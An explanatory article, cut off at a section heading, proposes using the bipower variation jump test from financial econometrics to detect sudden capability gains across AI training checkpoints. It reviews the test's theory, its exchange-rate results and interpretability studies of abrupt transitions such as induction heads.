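# Testing for sudden capability jumps during AI training with bipower variation

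## Capability curves and what counts as a jump

Bipower variation is a statistic from financial econometrics that separates the continuous movement of a price from its jumps. Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard introduced it in *Power and bipower variation with stochastic volatility and jumps* (2003) and built a formal test on it in *Econometrics of testing for jumps in financial economics using bipower variation* (2004). When they ran the test on exchange rates, it frequently rejected the hypothesis of a continuous path. Most of the jumps it detected were associated with governments' macroeconomic announcements.

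People who train AI models measure a model's score on a test repeatedly during training, and sometimes the score rises sharply. Suppose it is 20% after 5,000 training steps and 60% after 6,000, with no measurement in between. These two scores can't show whether the model's ability jumped or rose quickly but smoothly, by four points every hundred steps. Scores taken every hundred steps would show the difference, because a smooth learner would score 20, 24, 28, 32 and so on, while a model that jumped might score 20, 20, 21, 59, 60. The proposal is to apply bipower variation to such a series, so that a test with a known error rate replaces judgement by eye.

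### Making a capability curve

To draw a capability curve, researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains. They give every checkpoint the same test and plot the scores against the number of training steps (updates to the model's parameters), the number of tokens (word pieces) processed, or the computing power used.

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small language model with Meta's OPT design on 100 million words and saved it at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800. They then tested each checkpoint on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 grammatical categories. Each category has 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A checkpoint gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text. Accuracy is the share of pairs the checkpoint gets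 right, so the run yields 67 curves of accuracy over training, one for each category.

Saving the model at every step would have taken too much computing and storage, so Manna and colleagues saved often at the start, when behaviour changes quickly, and less often later. This schedule is sensible, but it makes the increments (the changes in score from one checkpoint to the next) hard to compare. A model that improved at a constant 0.01 points per step would show an increment of 2.5 points between their first two checkpoints and 9 points between the next two. The bipower test assumes equal spacing. The theory still holds if one relabels the axis so that the checkpoints count as equally spaced, but only when the gaps widen gradually, and here the gap grows from 250 steps to 900 at once.

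Scores can also fall. In 24 of the 67 categories, the model came to prefer the ungrammatical sentences early in training and never recovered. Bipower variation uses the absolute size of increments, so it would flag a sudden loss of ability as readily as a sudden gain. Anyone looking only for gains has to check the sign of the change separately.

Much of the public discussion of sudden gains concerns a different kind of curve, with model size on the horizontal axis. The best-known examples come from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that 450 researchers compiled. On most tasks performance rose smoothly with size, but on some it stayed near zero over a range of sizes and then rose sharply, as Quanta Magazine reported in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). The literature often uses the word "emergence" for sudden gains whichever quantity is on the horizontal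 axis. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), for example, defines it as a seemingly sudden ability that appears as training time, training data or model size increases.

The choice of axis matters a great deal for a jump test. The case for the bipower test applies only to single training runs, where successive checkpoints are the same model at different stages of training. Two points on a curve of capability against model size are separate models, each with its own random start. Training a third model of intermediate size doesn't fill in the path between them, because the smaller model never developed into the larger one. A chart of released models over calendar time is even further from a single path, because neighbouring models may differ in size, data and training method at the same time, and companies decide when each one appears.

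### Drift, diffusion and jumps

The theory behind the test treats a price, or here a score, as the sum of three kinds of movement. Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard write the path Y as

Y(t) = ∫ a(s) ds + ∫ σ(s) dW(s) + Σ cⱼ

with both integrals running from time 0 to time t and the sum running over the jumps up to time t. The first term is the drift, the smooth and systematic part, with slope a(s). The second is the diffusion part. W is Brownian motion, a path without breaks that wiggles at every scale and whose increments are independent and normally distributed, with variance equal to the time elapsed; the volatility σ(s) sets the size of the wiggles and may itself change over time. The last term adds up the jumps, of sizes c₁, c₂ and so on, each of which shifts the path instantly.

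Drift has an obvious counterpart in training, which is steady learning. A jump would be the abrupt arrival of a skill. The diffusion part is harder to place. Each update uses a random sample of the training data, so a model's ability can wander a little up and down around its trend, and one can call that wandering diffusion. Nothing in the training procedure guarantees that it behaves like Brownian motion, though, and the transfer from finance leans on that assumption. (Errors in measuring a checkpoint's score are a separate matter, since they affect the reading and not the path.)

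Mathematicians call a path of this type a semimartingale. It is a random path made up of a trend, whose total up-and-down movement is finite, and a fluctuation whose direction can't be predicted from the past. The class is so broad that we learn little from knowing a capability curve belongs to it. Measuring how much each component contributes to the curve's movement is more useful.

To find the quadratic variation of a capability curve, we divide a stretch of training into intervals, square the change in score over each one, and add up the squares. The quadratic variation is the limit of this sum as the intervals shrink towards zero. The curve's three components, which are smooth change, jumps and diffusion, behave very differently as the intervals shrink. Three example curves over the same stretch of training illustrate this. The first rises smoothly by 40 points, the second rises 40 points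 in a single jump, and the third is a pure diffusion with a standard deviation of 5 points over the whole stretch.

| Number of equal intervals | Smooth rise of 40 points | Diffusion (expected value) | One jump of 40 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,600 | 25 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 160 | 25 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 16 | 25 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 25 | 1,600 |

With n intervals, the smooth rise consists of n increments of 40/n points, and their squares add up to 1,600/n, which approaches zero as n grows. The diffusion's increments shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so each square is about 25/n and their sum stays at about 25. The jump falls within a single interval, however short, so its square stays at 1,600.

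The same holds for any continuous drift, straight or curved. The sum of squares is at most the largest single increment times the total distance travelled. The distance is finite, and the largest increment of a continuous path goes to zero as the intervals shrink, so the sum of squares goes to zero too.

What remains in the limit is the accumulated variance of the diffusion plus the squares of the jumps:

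[Y](t) = ∫ σ²(s) ds + Σ cⱼ²

Real data are sampled at some finite spacing, so they never reach the limit. The sum of squared increments at that spacing is the realized variance. In the top row of the table, which has one interval, a smooth rise and a jump give the same figure, as in the puzzle of the 20% and the 60%. Even with ten intervals, the smooth rise contributes more than six times as much as the diffusion, so steep learning curves are a serious worry for this test.

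Realized variance has another limitation, even with perfect data. It converges to the total of diffusion and jumps, and as Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard point out, the total alone does not show how much each contributed. Bipower variation, a sum built from neighbouring increments, converges to the diffusion part alone, so subtracting it from realized variance estimates the contribution of jumps. Financial researchers still use this comparison. In *Warp speed price moves* (2026), a study of share prices around earnings announcements, the two measures are almost equal on days without an announcement, as they should be if prices move continuously on those days.

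### Three meanings of "sudden"

In mathematics, a path has a jump, or discontinuity, at time t if its value at t differs from the value it was approaching just before. Whether a path has a jump does not depend on how often anyone measures it or on the units of the horizontal axis, since stretching or squeezing an axis cannot remove a discontinuity. The null hypothesis of the bipower test is that the path has no jumps.

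Taken literally, the definition does not fit training, because a model changes in separate updates and there is no model halfway between step 5,000 and step 5,001. The finest possible record is one score per step, and a sequence of separate scores is neither continuous nor discontinuous. Finance has the same difficulty, because prices move in ticks and trades arrive irregularly. Barndorff-Nielsen, Graversen and colleagues acknowledge in *Limit theorems for bipower variation in financial econometrics* that the theory does not match the data at very fine intervals, then set the problem aside for their proofs. The continuous path is an idealisation in both fields. It has proved workable for prices sampled every five minutes, which gives 288 returns a day, but few training runs have that many checkpoints.

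In data, "sudden" can only mean that a change is large for the time between observations. Diffusion moves a path by an amount proportional to the square root of that time, and *Nonparametric inference of gradual changes in the jump behaviour of time-continuous processes* (2017) treats this square root as the natural bound for telling jumps from volatility. Suppose a score's diffusion has a standard deviation of 5 points over 1,000 steps. A 4-point move between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart is then unremarkable. Over 10 steps, the standard deviation is only 0.5 points, so the same move is eight standard deviations.

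Machine-learning papers mostly use "sudden" in this looser sense, even when they borrow the mathematical vocabulary. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* calls the visible breaks in otherwise smooth curves of loss (the model's prediction error) "discontinuities". Such a break may well turn out to be a slope when the loss is measured more often. It may also depend on the axis, because a logarithmic axis compresses the second half of a run and can make a gradual late rise look abrupt. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by searching for abrupt changes on a linear training axis. It compares the variation in the counts of correct and incorrect words with the variation that chance alone would produce.

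The estimated date of a change depends on what kind of change one looks for. Manna and colleagues used two methods to date the point at which their model began to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. One method, CUSUM, picks the checkpoint where the average before and the average after differ most. The other, from the ruptures software library, looks for a shift in the whole distribution. For the nine categories that the model got right only late in training, CUSUM put the change at step 20,367 on average and ruptures at step 6,994.

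In the remaining sense, a gain is sudden if it departs from what a forecaster predicted from earlier scores or from smaller models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, notes that a model's overall loss is predictable before training starts, but that abrupt transitions make this kind of extrapolation fail for individual capabilities.

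A forecast can fail even when a capability curve has no jump. If a score stays at 20% for 5,000 steps and then climbs four points every hundred steps, a straight-line extrapolation fails, although the path is continuous. Abrupt gains can also be predictable. Traders know when a company will announce earnings, so they can expect a price jump that evening without knowing its direction. Barez and colleagues describe a comparable result for AI. Researchers fine-tuned small models (trained them further on a target task) and observed how much earlier a capability appeared. They could use the pattern to predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

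The bipower test looks for discontinuities by inferring a break in the path from increments that are large or small for their spacing. It doesn't use a forecast, so it can't detect a departure from one. This makes it an awkward fit for the people most likely to want an alarm. Someone deciding whether to prepare safeguards before the next stage of training usually cares whether the model is about to be far more capable than planned, and for that purpose a steep, smooth rise is as bad as a jump.

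Nobody seems to have tried the test on training data so far. Literature searches in December 2026 found no published study that applies a bipower test to a training curve. Barez and colleagues review methods for detecting transitions during training, from peaks in the slope of the loss to statistical models that divide a run into phases, but do not include bipower variation. For now, the evidence for or against using it on training curves has to come from its record on prices and from the known shapes of capability curves.

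## How the bipower test finds jumps in prices

Realized variance lumps the diffusion and the jumps together. Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard separated them by computing a second sum from the same increments, one that an occasional jump hardly changes, and comparing the two. Take a trading day, divide it into n equal intervals, and call the increments of the log price y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. Realized variance (RV) and bipower variation (BV) are

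RV = y₁² + y₂² + … + yₙ²

BV = (π/2) × (|y₁||y₂| + |y₂||y₃| + … + |yₙ₋₁||yₙ|)

RV doesn't depend on the order of the increments, but BV does, because it multiplies each increment by the next one.

### Why multiplying neighbours removes jumps

RV, as we saw, converges to the diffusion's accumulated variance ∫σ²(s)ds, called the integrated variance, plus the squared jumps. To see what BV converges to, suppose first that the day has no jumps and that volatility is steady at σ. Each increment is then about σu/√n, where u is a draw from the standard normal distribution. (The trend adds something proportional to 1/n, which becomes negligible beside 1/√n as n grows.)

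For BV we need the average size of an increment, ignoring its sign. The mean absolute value of a standard normal draw is

E|u| = 2 ∫₀^∞ u × e^(−u²/2)/√(2π) du = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798

Neighbouring increments are independent because they come from separate pieces of the Brownian motion. The product of the absolute values of two independent standard normal draws averages 0.798² = 2/π, or about 0.637, so the sum of the products converges to only 2/π of the integrated variance. The factor of π/2 is there only to correct this.

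A jump of size c enters only two of the products, one with the increment before it and one with the increment after. The jump stays the same size as n grows, but the neighbouring increments have a typical size of σ/√n, so both products shrink to zero. After multiplication by π/2, they add a total of about 2.5 × |c|σ/√n to BV.

This can be slow. The following table gives approximate expected values for a diffusion with a standard deviation of 5 points over the whole stretch, as in the earlier example, plus one jump of 40 points.

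| Number of equal intervals | RV | BV | RV − BV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,625 | 176 | 1,449 |
| 100 | 1,625 | 74 | 1,551 |
| 1,000 | 1,625 | 41 | 1,584 |
| Limit | 1,625 | 25 | 1,600 |

As the number of intervals grows, bipower variation (BV) converges to the diffusion's variance of 25, and the difference between realized variance and BV converges to the squared jump of 1,600. With ten intervals, BV is seven times too large. *Warp speed price moves* describes the same problem in share prices. At realistic sample sizes, big jumps push BV up, so the estimated contribution of jumps is too low and the test loses power.

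The method doesn't require knowing the number, timing or size of the jumps, or setting a threshold above which an increment counts as a jump. Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard also considered raising the two neighbouring increments to other powers, r and s, and found that jumps drop out of the limit as long as both powers are below 2. At a power of 2, the jump's square remains in the limit, as it does in RV.

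Sampling error can make RV − BV negative, even though the sum of squared jumps it estimates can't be. Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard suggested setting negative values to zero, which biases the estimate but means it rarely overstates the jumps by much. They also simulated 5,000 days to measure the accuracy of RV − BV without this change. The average daily variance in the simulation was 0.5, and a typical squared jump was 0.32. With 12 observations a day, 95% of the errors lay between −0.179 and 0.168, and with 288 the range narrowed to between −0.033 and 0.037.

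### Ten increments

Suppose a series has the increments 1, −1, 2, −1, 1, −2, 1, −1, 2, −1. Their squares add up to 19, which is RV. The products of neighbouring increments, ignoring signs, are 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 and 2. These add up to 15, so BV is 15 × π/2 = 23.6. The ratio of BV to RV is 1.24. It exceeds 1 because these increments vary less in size than normal draws would.

If the fifth increment changes to 9, its square rises from 1 to 81 and RV rises to 99. Only the fourth and fifth products change, to 1 × 9 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. The products now add up to 39, so BV is 61.3 and the ratio falls to 0.62.

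The difference RV − BV is 37.7, less than half of the 81 that the large increment contributes to RV. With so few observations, the neighbouring increments are large enough that their products with the large one add substantially to BV. The ratio BV/RV of 0.62 still looks low, but a test is needed to tell whether chance could have produced it.

### From a ratio to a test

If there are no jumps, RV and BV estimate the same quantity and differ only by sampling error. Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard showed that as n grows, the errors in the two sums, multiplied by √n, approach a joint normal distribution. With σ = 1, the variances are 2 for RV and 2.609 for BV, and the covariance is 2.

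The 2 for RV is the variance of a squared standard normal draw. For BV, the product of the absolute values of two independent draws has variance 1 − 4/π² ≈ 0.595. Neighbouring products share an increment, so they are correlated, with covariance 2/π − 4/π² ≈ 0.231. Each product has two neighbours, so the total is 0.595 + 2 × 0.231 = 1.057, and multiplying by (π/2)² gives 2.609.

The variance of the difference is then

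2 + 2.609 − 2 × 2 = 0.609

or exactly π²/4 + π − 5. BV is the noisier estimate, but its errors have a correlation of about 0.875 with those of RV, so most of the error cancels when we subtract one from the other. The difference has less than a third of the variance of RV alone, and this is what makes the comparison useful as a test.

When volatility isn't 1, the variance of the difference is 0.609 × ∫σ⁴(s)ds / n. The integral of the fourth power of volatility is called the integrated quarticity, and it has to come from the data. One could estimate it by adding up the fourth powers of the increments, but a jump would then inflate the estimate enormously and the test would hide the very thing it is looking for. Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard used quadpower variation instead, which applies the bipower trick to four neighbours at a time:

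Q = (π²/4) × n × (|y₁||y₂||y₃||y₄| + |y₂||y₃||y₄||y₅| + …)

In the ten-increment series with the jump, Q is 2,418. The estimate from fourth powers, (n/3) × Σy⁴, is 22,050.

They gave three versions of the test. Dividing each by √0.609, so that it follows a standard normal distribution when there are no jumps and n is large, we have

Linear: √n × (BV − RV) / √(0.609 × Q)

Ratio: √n × (BV/RV − 1) / √(0.609 × Q/BV²)

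Adjusted ratio: √n × (BV/RV − 1) / √(0.609 × max(1, Q/BV²))

Jumps make all three statistics more negative, so the test is one-sided. It rejects the hypothesis of no jumps at the 5% level if the statistic is below −1.645, and at the 1% level if it is below −2.326.

The adjusted version replaces Q/BV² with 1 whenever it falls below 1. Q/BV² estimates the integrated quarticity divided by the square of the integrated variance. Over a period of length 1, that ratio is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when volatility is constant. In a small sample the estimate can fall below 1, which makes the denominator of the test statistic too small and the statistic too extreme.

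For the ten increments with the jump, Q/BV² is 0.64, and the result depends on the version of the test. The linear statistic (−3.11) and the ratio statistic (−1.92) reject at the 5% level, but the adjusted statistic (−1.54) doesn't.

To see which version to trust, Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard simulated 5,000 days without jumps. They let volatility vary in the way they had earlier estimated for the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, with one component that fades over weeks and another that fades over hours. A test at the 5% level should reject on 5% of such days. The actual percentages were these:

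| Observations per day | Linear | Ratio | Adjusted ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 18.7 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| 72 | 10.9 | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| 288 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 1,152 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

With 12 observations, the linear test gives a false alarm on almost one day in five, so a value of −3.11 from ten increments is weak evidence. The adjusted test stays fairly close to its stated error rate even with so few observations. Brief bursts of volatility are a hard case because they resemble jumps. When Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard made the fast component of volatility fade five times as quickly, the adjusted test's false alarm rate rose only to between 7% and 8% at 12, 72 and 288 observations. They applied the adjusted version to real data, and "the test" means that version from here on.

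### Why the test needs dense observations

In the ten-increment series, one movement is nine times the size of most others and makes up 82% of RV, yet the test doesn't reject the hypothesis of no jumps. A training run with eleven evenly spaced checkpoints would also give ten increments.

Suppose we observe the same stretch four times as often. The increments of a diffusion shrink with the square root of the spacing, so we halve them and repeat the pattern four times to get forty increments, starting 0.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5, 0.5, −1. Without a jump, RV is still 19. If a jump of 9 replaces the fifth increment, RV becomes 99.75, almost what it was with the jump and ten increments. But the increments next to the jump now have absolute values of 0.5 and 1 instead of 1 and 2, so the products add up to only 28.5 and BV is 44.8. Compared with the ten-increment case, the ratio falls from 0.62 to 0.45 and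 the adjusted statistic from −1.54 to about −4.5, far beyond the 1% critical value.

The jump's neighbours are smaller, so the jump adds less to BV, and that alone would have moved the statistic to −2.2. The rest of the change comes from the factor √n, which has doubled. This factor reflects the fact that the ratio tends to differ less from 1 by chance when there are more observations.

If volatility is steady, the test rejects at the 5% level when the ratio is below 1 − 1.28/√n, where n is the number of increments. This threshold is 0.59 for ten increments, 0.80 for forty, and 0.92 for 288.

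Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard measured the test's power by adding one jump to each simulated day. They drew the jump's size from a normal distribution whose variance was 5%, 10% or 20% of the average daily variance of the continuous part. The table gives the percentage of days on which the adjusted test rejected the hypothesis of no jumps at the 5% level, with the threshold for steady volatility beside it.

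| Observations per day | Threshold for the ratio | Jump variance 5% | Jump variance 10% | Jump variance 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.63 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| 72 | 0.85 | 11 | 16 | 27 |
| 288 | 0.92 | 20 | 32 | 45 |

The rate in the top row is barely above the false alarm rate of 7%. With twelve increments, the test is only slightly more likely to reject on a day with a jump than on a day without one, so a rejection tells us almost nothing.

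The thresholds explain most of the pattern. A jump whose square equals 20% of the continuous variance lowers the ratio to 1/1.2 = 0.83 at best, which is far above the threshold for 12 observations, just below that for 72, and well below that for 288. Even with 288 observations, the test misses more than half of the jumps, mainly because jumps drawn from a normal distribution are often small. A rough calculation that assumes steady volatility suggests that about 48% of the simulated jumps were too small to bring the ratio below the threshold of 0.92.

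The test detects jumps more often when a day has more of them. With two jumps a day of the 20% kind, it rejected the no-jump hypothesis on 12%, 43% and 69% of days. Two jumps of the 10% kind gave results similar to one of the 20% kind (26% against 27% with 72 observations, and 52% against 45% with 288). Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard concluded that the total variance of the jumps matters a great deal, not just their number or individual size.

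By the threshold formula, the square of a single jump has to exceed roughly 1.28/√n times the continuous variance. The smallest jump the test can reliably find therefore shrinks only with the fourth root of n, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many observations. For a training run, going from 20 checkpoints to 40 improves the test only a little, and finding modest jumps takes hundreds of checkpoints.

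Two features of the simulations limit how well their results apply to training runs. First, Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard set the drift to zero, which is reasonable for an exchange rate over a day, but a capability curve is mostly drift. Second, they tested one day at a time. They recommend the test only for fairly short periods such as a day, and they mention simulations by the economists Huang and Tauchen in which its error rates were badly distorted over a year or ten years. Training has no natural unit like a trading day, so an analyst would have to choose how long a period to test.

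### What the theory assumes

The distribution of the test statistic relies on several assumptions about a path without jumps. The path must be a Brownian semimartingale, meaning a drift plus a diffusion part of the kind described earlier. This allows volatility to follow a daily pattern, shift abruptly or stay high for long periods, and none of these behaviors has to be modeled.

Volatility must stay above some positive level throughout. If it drops to zero, the path stops moving at random and the increments no longer look like scaled normal draws. A score that remains at exactly 0% for the first half of a run violates this assumption.

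Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard also assumed that drift and volatility are independent of the Brownian motion that drives the path. Share prices violate this assumption because their volatility tends to rise when prices fall, which economists call the leverage effect. Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard considered the assumption reasonable for exchange rates but a real limitation for shares. It would also be doubtful for training if the size of the fluctuations in scores changes as a model improves. Barndorff-Nielsen and colleagues removed the assumption in *Limit theorems for bipower variation in financial econometrics*. Their proof allows the same random shocks to move both the price and its volatility, and the limiting distribution keeps the same constant, π²/4 + π − 5. They still require volatility to be positive and to follow a fairly general random process of its own.

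The original proof that BV ignores jumps assumes that only finitely many occur in a finite time, so that as the intervals shrink, two jumps eventually never fall in neighbouring intervals. With coarse data, two jumps can still be neighbours. If the large movement in the ten-increment series is spread over two intervals, so that the fifth and sixth increments are 4 and 5, RV drops to 55 but BV stays at 61.3, because the two large increments are now multiplied together. The ratio is 1.11 and the test detects no jump. Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard point out that the theory works equally well with products of increments two or more places apart. Skipping one increment lowers the ratio to 0.80 here, though that is still far from significant with ten increments.

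Some price models contain infinitely many tiny jumps. Barndorff-Nielsen, Shephard and Winkel (2005) studied how bipower variation and related measures behave in such models. Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard (2004) briefly review this work in *Multipower Variation and Stochastic Volatility* and give three examples in which BV still converges to the integrated variance. But even with finitely many jumps, they could prove convergence to a normal distribution only for products whose individual powers are below 1, and in ordinary bipower variation the powers equal 1. This doesn't affect the false alarm rate, which concerns paths without jumps. However, someone who has found a jump and wants a margin of error for the continuous part should use a different measure, such as tripower variation, which multiplies three neighbours, each raised to the power 2/3.

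The last assumption is that the observations contain no measurement error. Neither the original papers nor the more general proof allows for such error. *Estimation of volatility functionals in the simultaneous presence of microstructure noise* (2009) introduces a modified bipower variation that remains accurate when each observed price contains an independent random error. The assumption is false for capability curves, since every score comes from a finite set of test questions.

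### Ten years of exchange rates

In the paper on testing, which appeared in its final form in 2006, Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard applied the test to the dollar's exchange rates with the German mark and the Japanese yen from December 1986 to November 1996. The data give the latest quote on the Reuters screen every five minutes, or 288 returns a day. They tested each day separately and repeated the exercise with coarser spacings. For the dollar and the mark, the results were as follows:

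| Returns per day | Share of variation due to jumps (%) | Days rejected at the 5% level (%) | Days rejected at the 1% level (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 21.5 | 20.2 | 9.0 |
| 48 | 12.6 | 21.9 | 11.4 |
| 72 | 10.2 | 22.5 | 12.0 |
| 144 | 7.6 | 22.0 | 11.6 |
| 288 | 5.4 | 18.1 | 9.2 |

The test rejected the hypothesis of no jumps on about 20% of days at the 5% level and about 10% at the 1% level, and results for the yen were similar. Based on the simulations, false alarms would account for only 6% or 7% of days at the 5% level. The test statistics for different days are nearly independent when there are no jumps, so over ten years an excess this large is too large to be chance. Something in the data departs from the assumptions, which could be jumps or measurement error. Successive five-minute returns were negatively correlated, probably because quotes bounce between buying and selling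 prices, and this alone inflated RV by an estimated 20% or so.

The estimated share of jumps falls by three quarters as the spacing between observations shrinks from two hours to five minutes. When observations are sparse, a fast but continuous movement can look like a jump. *Fact or friction* (Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij, 2014) later found that most jumps in five-minute data disappear in data on individual trades and quotes.

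More persuasive evidence comes from the dates. Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard picked out the days on which the dollar–mark rate had a high realized variance and a bipower ratio below 0.6, using five-minute returns. There were eight. Each contained one movement much larger than any other that day:

| Date | Time (GMT) | Move (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 September 1987 | 12:35 | −0.97 |
| 10 December 1987 | 13:35 | −1.44 |
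| 15 January 1988 | 13:35 | +2.03 |
| 12 February 1988 | 13:35 | +1.16 |
| 14 April 1988 | 12:35 | −1.65 |
| 17 May 1988 | 12:35 | +1.14 |
| 14 September 1988 | 12:35 | +0.96 |
| 17 October 1989 | 12:35 | −0.71 |

The US government publishes most of its economic statistics at 8:30 a.m. Eastern time, which is 12:30 GMT from early April to late October and 13:30 GMT the rest of the year. All eight movements therefore fall in the first five minutes after the usual time of an announcement. A day has 288 five-minute slots, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

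The test used no information about announcements, so the match is a real check on it. But these were the most extreme days in the sample, and the match is not evidence about the several hundred quieter days on which the test also rejected. The test gives a single result for the whole day, so the authors found the times of the movements by looking at the returns. Later tests can date individual jumps, and *Adaptive Test for Jump* (Ma and Feng, 2026) reviews and combines some of them.

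On 15 January 1988, the government announced that the US trade deficit had fallen to $13.22 billion in November from a record $17.63 billion in October. The dollar rose by about 2% within five minutes. With two-hour returns, the test was on the borderline of rejecting the hypothesis of no jump. The rejection became clear at shorter intervals, much as it did when the number of increments rose from ten to forty.

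In a second episode, from Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard's first paper on bipower variation, the comparison did not indicate a jump. On 19 August 1991, the day of the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow, the dollar rose by about 3% against the mark, more than on any of the eight days in the table. But the rise took about an hour and consisted of many positive five-minute returns in a row. Large returns were next to other large returns, so BV rose along with RV.

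## Three views of sudden gains during training

AI researchers disagree about whether sudden gains in capability are real jumps, a question that also arises with sharp moves in exchange rates. Some think a sudden gain marks a real event inside the model, others think the measurement method creates it, and others think progress is fast but continuous. Each view implies a different result from a jump test.

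### Gains as events inside the model

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, gave the best-known example of a real internal event. They followed 34 language models through training, from single-layer toy models to one with 13 billion parameters. They scored in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a passage and its loss on the 500th, which is usually lower because the model has more text to go on. In models with more than one layer, the score stayed below 0.15 nats (a unit of loss based on natural logarithms) for roughly the first 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then hardly changed.

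In the same window, the models developed what Olsson and colleagues call induction heads. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens a model uses for its next prediction. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. After "Mrs Dursley" has appeared twice in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, a model with induction heads predicts "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". This helps when the name repeats but hurts when the text continues with "Mrs Potter". During the transition, loss decreased for the ending of a repeated "Dursleys" and increased for the first "Mrs Potter", so one internal change suddenly improved one score and worsened another.

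Induction heads and in-context learning could emerge together because of a shared cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. An induction head normally needs two layers, because one head has to pass on information about the preceding token before another can search for it. Ordinary one-layer models never went through the transition, but they did when the researchers altered the architecture so that a head could use the preceding token directly. The same change made deeper models go through it earlier. The researchers also switched off attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all, and found that almost all of the in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads.

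The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues couldn't switch off heads in them and had only about 15 checkpoints of each. They acknowledge that having so few checkpoints makes a coincidence in timing less surprising. In these models the transition came 1% to 2% of the way through training. Fifteen evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 7% of the run apart, so the whole transition would happen before the first checkpoint.

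Even in small models, the "abrupt" change happens over a window of 2.5 billion tokens. With a checkpoint every 100 million tokens, a rise of 0.25 nats would spread over 25 increments of about 0.01 each. For a jump test, that looks more like the dollar's hour-long rise during the Moscow coup than its five-minute jump after the trade figures.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found a two-stage transition in BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained it three times from different random starts, and each time the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. As the fall began, some attention heads started to link words to their grammatical partners, such as a verb to its object. Chen and colleagues measured this by comparing the heads' strongest links with the grammatical annotation of 1,000 Wall Street Journal documents.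 Agreement rose sharply, then levelled off before accuracy on BLiMP, the benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, began to rise sharply.

To test whether the grammar skill depended on these links, they trained more models with a penalty on attention between grammatical partners. BLiMP accuracy was 67% with the penalty and 74% without it after 100,000 steps, and 62% and 75% after 300,000 steps. Neither of the two sharp changes clearly appeared in the penalised models. Applying the penalty only briefly instead made the internal change happen sooner and grow larger.

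Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the amount of grammatical structure in the attention heads and BLiMP accuracy across 25 BERT models that another group had released, so one can't infer a finished model's skill from this measure. They also acknowledge that a better architecture or better training settings might make such breaks disappear, in which case the breaks would be real but avoidable.

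A later paper, *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), argues that gradual training could produce an abrupt ability because a circuit (a group of components that together perform a task) contributes almost nothing until its last part is in place. Dong tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints, by disabling one part of the circuit behind each of seven capabilities. A median of 17% of the capability remained, whereas 50% to 83% should have remained if each part contributed its share. Disabling a random attention head outside the circuit did no damage. While a capability's score was still flat, Dong could also use a precursor inside the model to predict when the capability would appear, with a median error of 5% on six held-out models.

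Training settings can also predict when induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with many combinations of batch size B (the number of passages per update) and context size C (the length of each passage in tokens). Their formula for the number of updates before induction heads emerge is

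U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Multiplying the number of updates by the batch size B and the passage length C gives the number of tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula puts the transition at about 2,800 updates for a batch of 16 and about 780 for a batch of 512. The smaller batch takes more updates but fewer tokens, about 46 million compared with 407 million. Knowing the approximate time of the transition in advance would help with a jump test, because one could save closely and evenly spaced checkpoints around it and fewer elsewhere.

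The formula may not carry over to other tasks. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a deliberately minimal task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* and found that the time until induction heads emerge grows with the square of the context length. In Aoyama and colleagues' formula, longer contexts instead reduce the number of updates needed. To explain a similar conflict with another artificial task, Aoyama and colleagues say that longer contexts make it harder to find the right earlier token, but in ordinary text they also supply more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs.

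If sudden gains are internal events, a jump flagged on a capability curve should match a change inside the model at the same checkpoint or earlier. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which circuits for recalling facts formed during a performance plateau, before rapid improvement. It would therefore make sense to run the jump test on both an internal measure and the score, allowing for a lag between them. A stricter check is to change when the internal event happens, as Olsson and colleagues did by altering the architecture, since the flagged jump should shift with it.

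### Gains that measurement creates

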